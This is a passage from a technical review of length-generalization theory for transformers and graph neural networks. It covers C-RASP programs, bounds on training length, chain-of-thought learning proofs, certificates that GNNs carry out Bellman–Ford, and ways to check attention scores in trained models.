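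The researchers use C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count the positions where a condition holds and compare the counts, to find out which tasks qualify. These programs can find what followed an earlier occurrence of the current symbol, which is the basic operation for following an edge in a list. They provably cannot determine whether a string contains an even number of a given symbol. The theory also does not cover copying arbitrary strings or adding long numbers. The researchers trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols from 17 simple formal languages and tested them on lengths of 101 to 150. The transformers generalised on the 13 languages for which the researchers had found a C-RASP program and failed on the four for which they had proved that none exists.

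Two assumptions limit how far this applies to graphs. The first is that the set of symbols is finite and fixed, so if each node has its own token, the graph cannot have more nodes than there are symbols. The second is that the transformer multiplies attention scores by the logarithm of the input length, which counteracts dilution but is not part of a standard transformer.

The theorem also leaves open how long the training inputs must be. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) gives bounds on this length for small programs, and *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) covers the general case. Both papers assume a learner that sees every input up to some length.

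| Kind of C-RASP program | Training length that guarantees the right function |
|---|---|
| One layer, with numbers up to T | On the order of T² |
| Two layers with K heads, under further restrictions | T to a power proportional to K |
| Two or more layers, unrestricted | No computable bound |
| Equivalent to a transformer with fixed numerical precision | Exponential in the size of the program, and sometimes no less |

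The third row follows from the classic result that no algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. For any such equation, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues construct a program that accepts at least one string exactly when the equation has a solution. If someone could compute a sufficient training length, checking every string up to that length would reveal whether the equation has a solution.

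With fixed precision, the length has a bound, and Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, also calculate the number of examples. They prove that two such transformers without position information agree on all strings if they agree on every string up to some length C. For random training strings of up to K symbols, their bound on the error at greater lengths is proportional to

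1 / (number of examples × a(K))

where a(K) is the probability of at least C successes in K attempts, each with a chance of 1/s, and s is the number of symbols. Roughly, two functions may differ only after a series of up to C events in the input, and short strings rarely contain the whole series.

With s = 4 and C = 10, a(10) is about one in a million, while a(40) is about 0.56. Making the strings four times as long therefore reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of more than half a million, and making them longer still would at most halve that number. These figures come from an upper bound, but Henry and colleagues also prove that some tasks do have this trade-off. C in their theorem can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so the theorem does not give a practical training length. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) shows that a polynomial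 length is enough if one measures the strings in compressed form.

One of Henry and colleagues' idealised learners draws weights at random until they fit all the training examples. This biases it towards functions that many settings of the weights produce, which tend to be simple. As a result, a large network needs fewer examples to learn a simple function than its size would suggest.

None of these results shows that gradient descent finds the right function. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that it does for a task that resembles following a path with an instruction on each edge. The prompt lists links such as x₁ = g₁(x₀) and x₂ = g₂(x₁), and the network writes the value of each variable in turn. In one version, the values are positions on a dial and each instruction turns it by some amount.

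A one-layer transformer trained on chains of one and two steps solves dial problems with up to about d^c steps, where d is the vocabulary size and c is an unspecified constant between 0 and 1. If c were 1/2, a vocabulary of 10,000 would allow about 100 steps. The limit arises because a longer chain puts more irrelevant links in the prompt, which dilutes the model's attention.

If the instructions can be any reordering of the values, the guarantee covers only chains up to a constant multiple of the training length. Exactly one turn of a dial leads from 2 to 5, but 24 of the 120 reorderings of five values send 2 to 5, so a link with the wrong instruction may still give the right next value. Huang, Wen and colleagues show that such distractors keep attention from becoming as sharp as it does with a dial. The network can get past this limit by training on its own answers. In each round, it solves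 chains twice as long as before and then trains on those solutions, so going from 2 steps to 1,024 takes nine rounds.

The proof assumes that the feed-forward layer is trained first and attention second, with most of the attention matrix fixed at zero. Accuracy is measured for each step with the correct earlier steps supplied, so it does not directly measure how often the network gets a whole chain right on its own.

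### Certificates for graphs of every size

Graph neural networks can have much stronger guarantees about size. In these networks, each node stores some numbers and updates them from its neighbours' numbers, using the same function at every node. The classic Bellman–Ford algorithm for shortest paths works this way too. The source starts with distance 0 and all other nodes with a very large number. In each round, every node v computes

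new distance of v = minimum over u of (distance of u + length of the edge from u to v)

where u ranges over v's neighbours and v itself. After K rounds, each node has the length of its shortest route with at most K edges.

Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, begin with a network that has five trainable numbers and takes the minimum over neighbours. They train it on eight graphs, each a path of one or two edges. They prove that if the error at every node of these graphs is below ε/20, one round on any graph is accurate to within a relative error of ε plus an absolute error of ε. The network can respond to its inputs in only four ways, each a linear formula, and the eight graphs are enough to identify the right one and determine its coefficients.

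A larger network has more ways to fit small graphs without learning the Bellman–Ford algorithm. Nerem and colleagues therefore add a penalty for each non-zero weight. They prove that if a network's penalised loss on a certain small set of graphs is close enough to the minimum, the network carries out Bellman–Ford on every graph, with an error proportional to the gap. Such a loss certifies that the network generalises, because anyone can check it without knowing how training went.

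In the experiments, they used a similar penalty that is easier to optimise. They trained two-layer networks on small graphs, mostly paths, to carry out two rounds, and ran the same network three times to carry out six. The table shows the average relative error on random graphs where nodes had about five neighbours.

| Nodes | Two rounds, no penalty | Two rounds, penalty | Six rounds, no penalty | Six rounds, penalty |
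|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 0.2% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 0.4% | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 0.4% | 9.5% | 0.4% |

Graph size made little difference over two rounds, even without the penalty. The penalty mattered most when the network ran repeatedly, because small errors could then build up.

Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, reduce the training set for K rounds to K + 1 paths. If the penalised loss is within ε of its minimum, and ε is below 1/2, the error on every K-round distance x is at most ε(x + 1). With ε = 0.01, a distance of 9 would be off by at most 0.1. In their experiments, the error stayed around 0.3% on graphs of up to 1,024 nodes.

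The certificate covers every graph size but not every path length. A network with K layers finds paths of at most K edges, like the second function in the connectivity example, and has to run repeatedly to find longer ones. The input must also mark the source node. Wittig and colleagues do not prove that gradient descent reaches a low enough loss, and some constants in their theorem grow exponentially with K.

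They also prove a more general theorem for other algorithms. It requires a finite set of graphs that contains a close match for every possible graph. Two graphs are close if the network gives similar answers on both, and so does the algorithm. Such a set exists for networks that take the minimum, maximum or mean over neighbours, but not for those that take a plain sum, because a node can have any number of neighbours and no finite set contains a close match for every number. The theorem therefore does not apply to networks that use plain sums, though they might still learn the algorithm.

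### Why softmax attention has no such certificate

If a node gains a thousand neighbours that offer only longer routes, the minimum it computes does not change. Edges elsewhere in the graph do not affect the update either, because each node reads only from its neighbours. A transformer that reads an edge list has to find the relevant edge among all the edges, which gets harder as the list grows because of the dilution that Veličković and colleagues proved.

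The theorem of Wittig and colleagues also covers networks that take the mean, so averaging alone does not prevent a guarantee. They use such a network for PageRank, which repeatedly averages the scores of a node's neighbours. To follow an edge, however, a network has to select one item, no matter how many others there are. A softmax head with bounded scores cannot keep selecting a single item as the graph grows, so it does not meet the theorem's requirement that one network approximate the algorithm at every size.

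### Checking a trained model

Whether any of these guarantees applies to a trained model depends on properties that an experimenter can measure, at least in part.

| What the model needs | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Each name matches itself better than any other name | Read the attention scores for all pairs of names, including unseen ones, and find the smallest gap |
| The gap is wide enough for larger graphs | Repeat the measurement on graphs of increasing size |
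| All names play the same role | Measure how far the table of scores is from having one value on the diagonal and one value elsewhere |
| The place of an edge in the input does not matter | Move the edge list along the input and compare the scores |
| Enough layers or written steps for the distance | Find the distance at which accuracy drops, and compare it with the theoretical limit |

The experimenter has to find the heads that follow edges and measure the gap between each one's highest and lowest scores, because an average over all heads is not very informative. In Gemma 7B, for example, Veličković and colleagues found an average gap of 5.8 but a maximum of 32.7.

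For the one-layer tree network, the table of scores can serve as a certificate. Suppose the vocabulary has 2,000 names, and every name's score with itself is at least 12 higher than any competing score. The correct edge then gets at least 99% of the weight in any tree whose prompt and written steps take up at most about 1,600 columns. If the network also settles on a single name after each step, errors cannot build up, so checking the table's four million scores is enough to certify every tree within that limit.

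In an ordinary transformer with several layers, a good table of scores does not guarantee correct output, because other heads or the feed-forward layers can override the result. Interventions such as those of Brinkmann and colleagues can test whether the output depends on the edge-following heads, but only on the graphs tested. Ordinary training also breaks several assumptions of the proofs, such as fixed value matrices and orthogonal embeddings. None of these works identifies a small set of graphs on which a low loss would guarantee that such a transformer is correct on unseen graphs.
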